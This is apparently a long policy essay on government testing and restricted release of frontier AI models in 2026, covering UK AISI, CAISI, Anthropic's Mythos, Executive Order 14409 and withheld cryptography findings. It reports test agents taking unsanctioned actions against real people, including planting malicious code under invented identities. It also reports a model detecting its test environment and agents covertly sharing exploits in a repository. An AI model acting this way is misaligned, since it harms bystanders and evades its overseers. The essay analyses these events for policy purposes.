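Government testing works against the advice in RAND's scale to reduce the number of people with access to a model and ways to reach it. The added risk depends on the kind of access. Testers who query a model on the developer's servers never hold the weights, so they cannot lose them. Testing on a classified network with no outside connection requires a copy of the model inside that network, and the government must protect that copy to the same standard as the developer protects the original.

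Testers hold things worth stealing even if they don't have the model's weights. A thief who stole an account with access to a model without safeguards could make requests that the public version refuses, or train another model on its unfiltered answers. Documents about the safeguards and their known weaknesses would help an attacker plan.

The risk grows with the number of testers. If each outside organisation has an independent 2% chance a year of losing something important, the chance that at least one of five does so in a year is nearly 10%. This favours a few well-protected testers over many, and short periods of access over permanent accounts.

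In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human developer rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

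The institute had connected the agents to the internet and disabled the developers' hacking filters to see the models' full abilities. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that it had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. The models' weights did not leak. But the conditions that made the test informative also made it dangerous to outsiders, and a test with weaker security could well have exposed the models too.

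The institute's staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour of a security alert, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. They then searched roughly 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour. The response was quick, but having to search old transcripts suggests that nobody had been watching the tests closely enough as they ran. The institute is adding real-time monitoring and finer control over network connections.

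The institute has also moved some of this work into simulations. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulated settings more often than earlier OpenAI models. Simulations protect bystanders, but a model may detect that it is in one. In an earlier experiment, an agent in a closed test environment worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity, despite measures to prevent this.

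### When a developer says no

Anthropic acknowledged that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had both contributed to the British incident, and it paused some outside hacking tests. On 1 September, weeks after the disclosure, it launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model, and that similar American organisations did get access.

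The incident is an obvious possible reason, but there may be others. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, was puzzled that the institute had been able to test Mythos 5, which was also restricted to selected American organisations. Testing after release could still find problems, but customers would already have the model.

The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said the episode showed that an institute that relies on developers' voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes, however, that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra only days before, and that Anthropic had given it an earlier Mythos model in April. A single refusal does not establish that Anthropic has a policy of refusing tests, but it does show that a developer can withhold a model just when testers have reason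 to worry about its predecessor.

Testers who do get access cannot make anyone act on what they find. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that remain secret, so outsiders cannot judge the quality of its work from these documents.

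### A small office under political pressure

CAISI has roughly 30 staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer puts its funding at about $15 million, a little over a sixth of the British budget. Transformer's figure is higher mostly because it includes a $10 million loan spread over two years. By either estimate, Britain spends roughly $80 million to $90 million on testing models built mainly in America.

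The office has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since filled in.

The White House had CAISI delete the May announcement within days because it would conflict with a planned executive order, according to Gold in the CNN report *‘It feels like early COVID’*. Officials also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public. In June they ordered a pause in its reports on models (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*), and by November the office had stopped publishing its research. A joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 did appear in July on the British institute's website.

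Secrecy about results has also been a problem in Britain. Raconteur reported that the British institute had at one point evaluated 22 models, all anonymised, but published only two detailed evaluations. It has since become much more open, publishing reports on named models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

The executive order, signed in June, lets the NSA decide which models pass a classified threshold for hacking ability. The government then asks their developers for up to 30 days' access (Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026)). In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to the White House, which blamed the change on poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to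 White House* (2026). By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Some critics fear the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, according to the Associated Press story that ABC News carried. Others think being closer to the president could bring the office more attention and money. Both could happen, but the danger to the office's independence is greater while its reports are secret, because outsiders could not tell whether an official had softened one.

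### The case for voluntary testing

Governments can run some tests that companies cannot because they have information that companies lack. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gives the example of checking whether a model knows classified information and might reveal it, which a company cannot do without knowing the secrets. OpenAI argues that no U.S. state could fully match the expertise and access needed to test the most advanced systems, and it wants a stronger CAISI. It also wants a single set of national rules, which would be more convenient for it than different rules in each state, but its point about expertise holds regardless.

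The best argument against making testing compulsory is the quality of the help that companies gave testers voluntarily in 2025. A law can require a company to hand over a model by a certain date, but it is much harder to require engineers to build special versions, explain the design of their safeguards and answer messages every day. Companies that expected a regulator to use each weakness against them might send lawyers to the meetings instead, and disclose only what they had to.

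This worry is reasonable but easy to overstate. Bank supervisors have legal powers, and banks still share much confidential information with them. Voluntary access has also proved unreliable, as the case of Mythos 5.1 shows. A legal minimum, such as testing every model above a certain level of danger, need not prevent closer voluntary cooperation. Proposals for compulsory testing are before Congress.

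Confidentiality matters under either system. American law already makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets without authorisation, and exempts those secrets from freedom-of-information requests. These protections should reassure a company worried about leaks to its rivals, but they will not stop a foreign hacker. To reduce the risk of hacking, developers can keep model weights on their own servers wherever possible, limit how long each tester's account lasts and record what testers do with it.

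CAISI could publish some results without revealing secrets. For each model, it could report whether it tested the model before release, how long it had, whether it found serious weaknesses, and whether it checked the fixes. None of this would help an attacker much. With GPT-5.5, for example, customers would have learned that the final safeguards had not been verified, and OpenAI would have had a reason to leave time for another round of testing.

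## Restricted release of a dangerous model: Mythos and Executive Order 14409

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into software that the company would not sell it to the public. Anthropic instead gave access to about 50 organisations so they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, turned this kind of staged release into a government programme. The order disclaimed compulsory licensing, but by December officials had reportedly rejected or pulled back several models.

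### What Mythos could do

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the restricted release, reported that within a few weeks Mythos had found thousands of zero-days (previously unknown flaws), including some in every major operating system and web browser.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a simple method. The researchers put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection and asked Mythos, in a prompt of about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model first ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain one. Many copies then worked in parallel, each on a different file, reading the code, guessing at flaws and running the program to test the guesses. A final copy threw out reports that were correct but trivial.

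One find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. When OpenBSD sends data, it keeps a list of gaps, the stretches that the receiving computer has not yet acknowledged. An attacker could crash the machine with a single acknowledgement that made OpenBSD delete the only gap on the list and then try to add a new one after it, when it had no entry left to attach it to. To trigger both steps, the acknowledged stretch had to start both before the gap and after the last byte acknowledged so far, which should have been impossible. But OpenBSD never checked that the start was plausible, and it compared positions by subtracting one 32-bit number from another. A start about 2³¹ (2.1 billion) positions away made both subtractions overflow, so OpenBSD accepted both conditions and crashed.

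The thousand runs that yielded this flaw and several dozen other findings cost under $20,000 in total, or about $20 per run. RAND assumes that a criminal syndicate has a budget of $1 million, which would pay for 50 such searches.

An attacker who knows of a flaw still has to write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Mythos differed most from earlier models in its ability to write exploits. Given flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an attack in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by the model's ability to combine small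 weaknesses into complete attacks.

These are a company's claims about its own product, and the security expert Bruce Schneier doubts some of them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. His objection is fair, although Anthropic had a reason to withhold the details, since over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired in April. His claim about Mythos, even if correct, concerns finding flaws more than exploiting them.

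Carlini and colleagues expect such models to favour defenders eventually, because programmers can use them to remove flaws before their code ships. Before then, the danger is that attackers can use the models to find flaws in old software that nobody has fixed yet. Anthropic hoped that restricting Mythos would give defenders a head start.

### Who got access, and what they repaired

Anthropic chose the first members itself. Eleven other organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 more that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

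By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* relays results from two participants. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as a comparable scan with an older Claude model had found in Firefox 148.

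Repairs elsewhere lagged far behind. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and flagged more than 6,000 serious flaws. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* counted only 97 patches that had reached such projects, although it mixes up the partners' finds with Anthropic's own. If the two figures belong together, maintainers had fixed under 2%. Anthropic agreed that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and repairing them. The delay also leaves a long list of unrepaired flaws that attackers would have reason to steal. The same head start helped many open-source projects much less than it helped Mozilla, because they depend on a few volunteers rather than paid staff who know the code.

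Access then widened quickly. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It said no developer that it knew of yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

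A week later Anthropic anyway released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with filters against dangerous requests. Anthropic set the filters conservatively and expected them to block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Defenders had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before the public got a model of the same class.

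The less restricted version has also become easier to get. In August Anthropic extended Mythos 5 to more defenders through security companies and offered open-source developers $35 million in free use, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Six months before October, access was limited to a hand-picked list. Since 6 October, security professionals with a paid account have been able to apply for one of three levels of access under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which covers Mythos 5.1. Unlike Meta, which also took applications for LLaMA, Anthropic keeps the weights and can close an account.

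### Outsiders on the first day

Unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They belonged to a private Discord group and guessed the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member was an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the address using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. About two weeks later, the group reportedly still had access but had not used the model for cyberattacks.

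Tech Brew's *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA* (2026) reported that CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, was still waiting for the model at that point. The NSA and the Commerce Department's testing office already had it, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

The outsiders never had the model's weights, so the incident was much less serious than the LLaMA leak. Anthropic found no evidence that the incident had affected its own systems. But the company said it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access, which suggests that its monitoring had not caught people who had been using its most closely guarded model for two weeks.

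The incident is weaker evidence against sharing with many partners than it first appears. Nobody has reported that a Glasswing member let the outsiders in. They came through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, and could have done so even if the model had no outside partners. The incident is stronger evidence that a list of approved organisations understates how many people can reach a model, since each organisation has contractors too.

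More partners add risk, just as more outside testers do. If each partner has an independent 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is about 40% with 50 partners and about 87% with 200. Anthropic would have to cut each partner's risk to about 0.25% to keep the overall risk at 40% with 200 partners. Strict entry requirements might reduce a power company's risk that far, but it is harder to imagine them doing so for thousands of individual applicants.

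### What the order provides

Anthropic decided alone that Mythos was too dangerous to sell and who should have it. Executive Order 14409, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the government a part in both decisions. The process has four steps:

1. Several agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
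2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model passes it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that get early access.

Under the order, the 30 days precede a model's release to partners, although many summaries say they precede its public release. A developer that also wanted to give its partners a month of early access would have to start about two months before its public launch. The benchmark covers only hacking, so the order would not apply to a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

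Another part of the order addresses the bottleneck that Project Glasswing ran into. The Treasury, working with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, must form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to prevent duplicate searches for flaws, confirm the flaws found, and decide which to repair first. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, found it unclear why the Treasury should run the clearinghouse instead of CISA, and suggested that the choice reflected Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's large role in AI policy. The NSA's involvement is awkward because it can use unrepaired flaws to spy on foreign networks, and the order does not require it to hand over every flaw it finds.

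Under the order's best-known clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The clause limits only what officials may do under that section, and a later provision leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact. Another provision prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government.

Companies also can't opt out of every part of the process. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank: "You can decline the program. You can’t decline the label." The NSA can label a model using a test that its developer may never see.

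### How 90 days became 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version, with a 90-day review period, on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. Trump told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

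Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) relays a Politico report that Sacks feared voluntary vetting would act as licensing in practice and slow down new models, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. The fear that vetting could become mandatory seems well founded. Once the agencies have a test, trained staff and a routine, a later government only has to remove the right to refuse, perhaps after a bad cyberattack.

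The length of the review mattered because developers release models so often. Neil Chilson, also of the Abundance Institute, pointed to a recent three-month period with six releases. At that rate, the government would be reviewing about six models at any time if each review took 90 days, and about two if each took 30.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought that without the order, officials would still get access through private, case-by-case arrangements, and that they might overreact to the first serious AI-enabled attack. Others in Trump's coalition wanted the government to do much more. A few days before the cancelled ceremony, the commentator Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had asked for mandatory testing.

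WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that the administration changed little of substance in the version Trump signed, apart from shortening the period to 30 days. Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases. According to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, he also wrote that the people involved had agreed to apply the order only to large jumps in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not to incremental new versions. The order itself contains no such limit and leaves the threshold to the classified process.

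### Two interventions in June

On 12 June, ten days after the executive order was signed, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. The department acted under export-control law, using a power that the order had not changed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received the directive at 5:21 p.m. and disabled both models for all customers to ensure compliance.

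Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to the company, the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, and had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Officials may have known more than they told Anthropic. The company had spent the weeks before the launch voluntarily testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, among others, but this did not protect it from a recall.

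The administration later lifted the restrictions, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). While the restrictions were in force, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI agreed to a government request to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI did not think this should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

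The Center, a left-leaning think tank, argues that such steps amount to licensing and contradict the order. The claim that they contradict the order is legally doubtful, because the order restricts only its own section on frontier models and Commerce acted under a different power. The licensing claim is hard to dispute for GPT-5.6, because the company held back the model when officials asked and released it when they agreed, with no published standard to meet in between. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, described the result as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

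### The unpublished framework

On 4 August the White House presented the voluntary framework the order had called for. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the meeting, and that those present agreed to the framework. The White House has not published it, although the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" something to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

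People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It excludes open-weight models. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, during which the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials did not let the companies scan or photograph the document, Axios reported in September.

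Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's assurance about delays. A company can avoid a delay if the government's month with the model overlaps with the company's own final testing, but little of that testing remains when a model is nearly ready to launch.

It is unclear who has submitted a model. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models", but he did not name any companies or say whether any had provided an unreleased model. Defense One notes that "access" could mean testing a model, running it inside the government or using it through the company's service. Kosiba may have been speaking partly as a customer, since another June directive required intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay.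 Even so, access to "all the models" would go far beyond the occasional leap in hacking ability that Sacks had described.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The clearest sign of its effect came on 6 December, when *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. The article, which is mainly about the administration's request that developers pause some cryptography research, also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models".

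VandeHei does not name the models, cite a source or explain what a rejection involves. The order gives nobody the power to reject a model. Developers may have agreed to hold their models back, or officials may have relied on another power, as they did in June. The "several" models could also include Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, in which case the report contains less new information than it seems to.

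### A reviewer that is also a customer and an opponent

A developer may lawfully refuse a review, but it has to consider what else the government could do to it. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that large technology companies were pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts.

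Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, gave other companies an idea of what can happen if they refuse the government. Anthropic had restricted certain military uses of its models, and when it declined to relax some of those limits, the department designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work with the department a day after the government moved against Anthropic.

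The NSA is part of the department that Anthropic has taken to court. Anthropic is supposed to give the agency its most dangerous unreleased models, and the NSA's director uses a secret test to decide which models the order covers. There is no public evidence that the NSA has treated Anthropic unfairly. But if it did, the company would have trouble proving it, and the order gives it no right of appeal.

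Some cooperation continued despite the dispute. The NSA obtained exceptions, and by August it was using versions of Mythos experimentally, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Defense One. It tested the defences of American military networks and assessed how well the model could find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. One part of the department was relying on a company that another part had called a risk. The two sides apparently kept working together because each needed something from the other, which does not require much trust. A developer whose model the NSA could easily do without would have less protection in such a dispute.

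In its June statement, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Such a process would probably serve both sides better than the present arrangement. A company that cooperates because it fears losing contracts has a reason to disclose as little as it can. If it knew the grounds for a refusal, it could prepare for the test and challenge the result.

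### Who gains from early access

Early access is valuable, and organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A software company that has such a model can repair its products while its competitors wait. Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that officials who help choose partners can "pick winners and losers", but thought the security benefits outweighed this risk. The Center for American Progress describes a more alarming hypothetical, in which an administration secretly gives its own party's national committee a new model before an election and withholds it from the other party's.

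There is a good case for starting with large organisations. A flaw in a major browser or operating system can expose hundreds of millions of people, so an hour spent repairing it does more good than an hour spent on an obscure program. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This supports choosing partners by how many people depend on their software. The government could publish that criterion, and probably most of the names, without helping an attacker much.

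Smaller AI developers have a different complaint. Those not invited to the August meeting have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The newsletter writer hightechir adds in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that a developer must approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. Some companies that publish their weights worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Others may gain because they can launch without waiting for a review. It is too early to tell which effect is larger.

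It is also unclear whether foreign governments, including allies, can be trusted partners under the framework, although NATO had Mythos Preview by June. That uncertainty may have contributed to Anthropic's decision in September to launch Mythos 5.1 without a British test, but nobody has shown a connection.

### What outsiders and reviewers cannot see

Some of the secrecy is justified. A published benchmark would show attackers which skills the NSA considers most dangerous and let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. These reasons do not apply to the framework's definitions, deadlines and confidentiality rules. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a rough screen, based on computing power or general ability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

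Supporters of stricter rules and supporters of fewer rules have both criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable safety rules, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know what it contains. Nolan reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Without a public standard, neither side can tell whether the models that officials reportedly rejected were dangerous, or whether the government treated their developers equally. Even publishing an annual count of the models reviewed, delayed and released would help.

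Reviewers may never see a model that a company keeps for itself. A developer can ask the NSA whether a model under development is covered, but the 30 days of access depend on a plan to release it to partners. A company that uses the model only for its own research has no such release date. The SL5 Task Force designed its draft standard with this kind of company in mind, and the most capable models may be kept inside such companies much of the time.

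A model can cause harm before it is released. OpenAI researchers traced a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to agents involved in evaluating an unreleased model in May 2026. According to Nolan's summary of their account, the agents struggled with the security tasks OpenAI had set and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, which over time they used to share partial exploits and assign work. According to Axios, the framework has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models.

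The framework restricts who may use a model during the government's review, and Nolan reads this as a limit on the developer's staff. If so, the limit lasts at most a month and applies only to a model that the company has chosen to submit shortly before launch. Starting the review when employees first use a model for real work would cover more of their use. It would still have missed the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was only testing the model when the incident began.

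## Withholding dangerous findings: the cryptography discoveries of 2026

A dangerous discovery can leak even if the model that made it is never released. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI testing unreleased models discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, which in December urged organisations to replace older cryptographic methods but did not name the affected ones. A mathematical discovery may fit in a few pages, so the limits on outgoing data that protect model weights would do little to stop it from leaking.

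### What a mathematical weakness means

Most secure connections rely on public-key cryptography, in which each user keeps a private key secret and shares a public key. The system is safe as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one in a reasonable time. To do so in RSA, a widely used method, an attacker would have to split a very large number into its two prime factors. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a secret number, and the public key is the point reached by adding a starting point on a curve to itself that many times. Recovering the number from the point is extremely slow, even though computing the point is quick.

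The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit curve, a common size, takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on an ordinary computer. At a billion billion steps a second, that would take roughly 11 trillion years. An attack that needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps would still take about 40,000 years, but one that needed 2⁸⁰ would take two weeks. Cryptographers might call the curve broken in both cases, although only the two-week attack would be of much use to a spy. The companies have not disclosed how much work their findings save.

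A large enough quantum computer would also break RSA and elliptic curves, and cryptographers have spent years preparing for that. In 2024 NIST published its first post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematical problems. Replacements therefore existed before anyone announced the new weaknesses.

### From private reports to a public warning

In an account that names no source, VandeHei traces the affair to private conversations that began in the summer. By this account, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei adds that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and that the administration asked the companies to pause it.

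A Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), added dates from two unnamed people. One said Anthropic had held off AI-powered cryptography work since October. Google's research had reportedly nearly stopped in November. Other news organisations had already reported a pause at OpenAI.

The public record is firmer from 2 December, when the NSA told the owners of national security systems, which include classified and military networks, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It disclosed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some systems in use, and said these discoveries and quantum computing together presented "a significant threat". The same day, in a joint statement with CISA and the White House cyber office, the NSA said recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread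 threat" to the cryptography concerned.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two texts. They are compatible if the attack is still too slow to use. Equipment bought today may stay in service for many years, and an enemy can record messages now and read them once the attack improves.

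Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reported that Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in backing the government's call. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, added little the next day. According to Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), it named no algorithms and seemed to address only separate research that Anthropic had published on 30 November. That research concerned lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards, and outside cryptographers judged it interesting but no threat to anything in use.

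On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the government had been referring to their discoveries. They wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when, and withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of any algorithms. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

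### Whether every company paused

The pause is probable but undocumented. The two people in the Geo News story said that all three companies had stopped at the NSA's request, but VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats the Reuters story as confirmation. However, Anthropic and Google had not responded to Reuters, and OpenAI had declined to go beyond the joint statement, which does not mention a pause.

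Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to acknowledging a government request. On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he said the government had correctly decided that it should determine how such sensitive work is done and "who sees what when". He did not say what the government had asked for.

On 8 December the NSA replied, in a statement that Lotz published, that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies. DiMolfetta pointed out that the agency did not say whether it had asked them to pause or narrow their cryptography research. It could have requested a pause in that field and still believe that it was not slowing technology in general.

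The NSA may also want lasting rules. It has reportedly shown the companies proposals that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, give the agency a first look at significant findings, and limit customers' ability to find weaknesses with commercial models. Reuters could not determine whether the government meant to make these rules compulsory or who would enforce them. The companies say they are already adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, which would partly meet the proposal to limit customers.

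### How coordinated disclosure buys time

Security researchers have long handled ordinary software flaws through coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker privately, and the two agree on a period of silence, often about 90 days. The maker writes and distributes a fix, and then the finder publishes the details. By the time most attackers learn of the flaw, careful users have installed the fix. The publication date also pressures the maker, which might otherwise leave the flaw unfixed.

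Withholding a dangerous finding works best when few people know about it and the fix is quick to install. A browser maker, for instance, can update many millions of copies within days. In the cryptography case, it was a big advantage that the replacement standards were ready, but no single company can install them everywhere. Banks, phone makers, power companies and website operators each have to find where they use the old methods and replace them.

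Some device owners will have to buy new equipment. The NSA singled out the components that check whether a device's software is genuine, because owners may be unable to change the algorithm once the device is in use. It also wants new systems to have enough spare memory and processing power for later changes. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, judges readiness more by this ability to change algorithms than by confidence in any one of them. That seems sensible, since the next weakness could be in the new standards.

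Anthropic and OpenAI know exactly what they found and have plenty of money and engineers, yet they do not expect to finish until 2027. A hospital will probably take longer, and it does not know which of its systems are most exposed. Keeping the algorithm's name secret therefore harms defenders. The harm is small for an organisation that can replace RSA and elliptic curves together, but larger for one that must replace them in stages and might have moved its most important records off the weakest method first.

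Withholding an attack on an encryption method protects messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded only until the attack becomes known. Suppose a company needs three years to replace the method, and its messages must stay secret for ten years after they are sent. A message sent on the last day before the switch is safe only if the old method holds for 13 years from today. Keeping the attack secret during the three-year replacement would stop the eavesdropper from reading messages in that time, but would not protect them for the ten years afterwards.

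### How long the secret can last

Outsiders began to narrow down the affected cryptography within two days. The NSA had to tell operators what to remove, and *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that its guidance listed several methods, including some widely used to secure websites. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known cryptography library, inferred from the list that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Schneier wrote that a reliable source had described one such curve, P-256, as broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people.

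Neither account has official confirmation, and Soghoian, who collected them, warned that such clues may be inaccurate. Even if they are right, a rival that learned which curve is weak would still be far from knowing how to attack it, but it would know where to direct its computing power.

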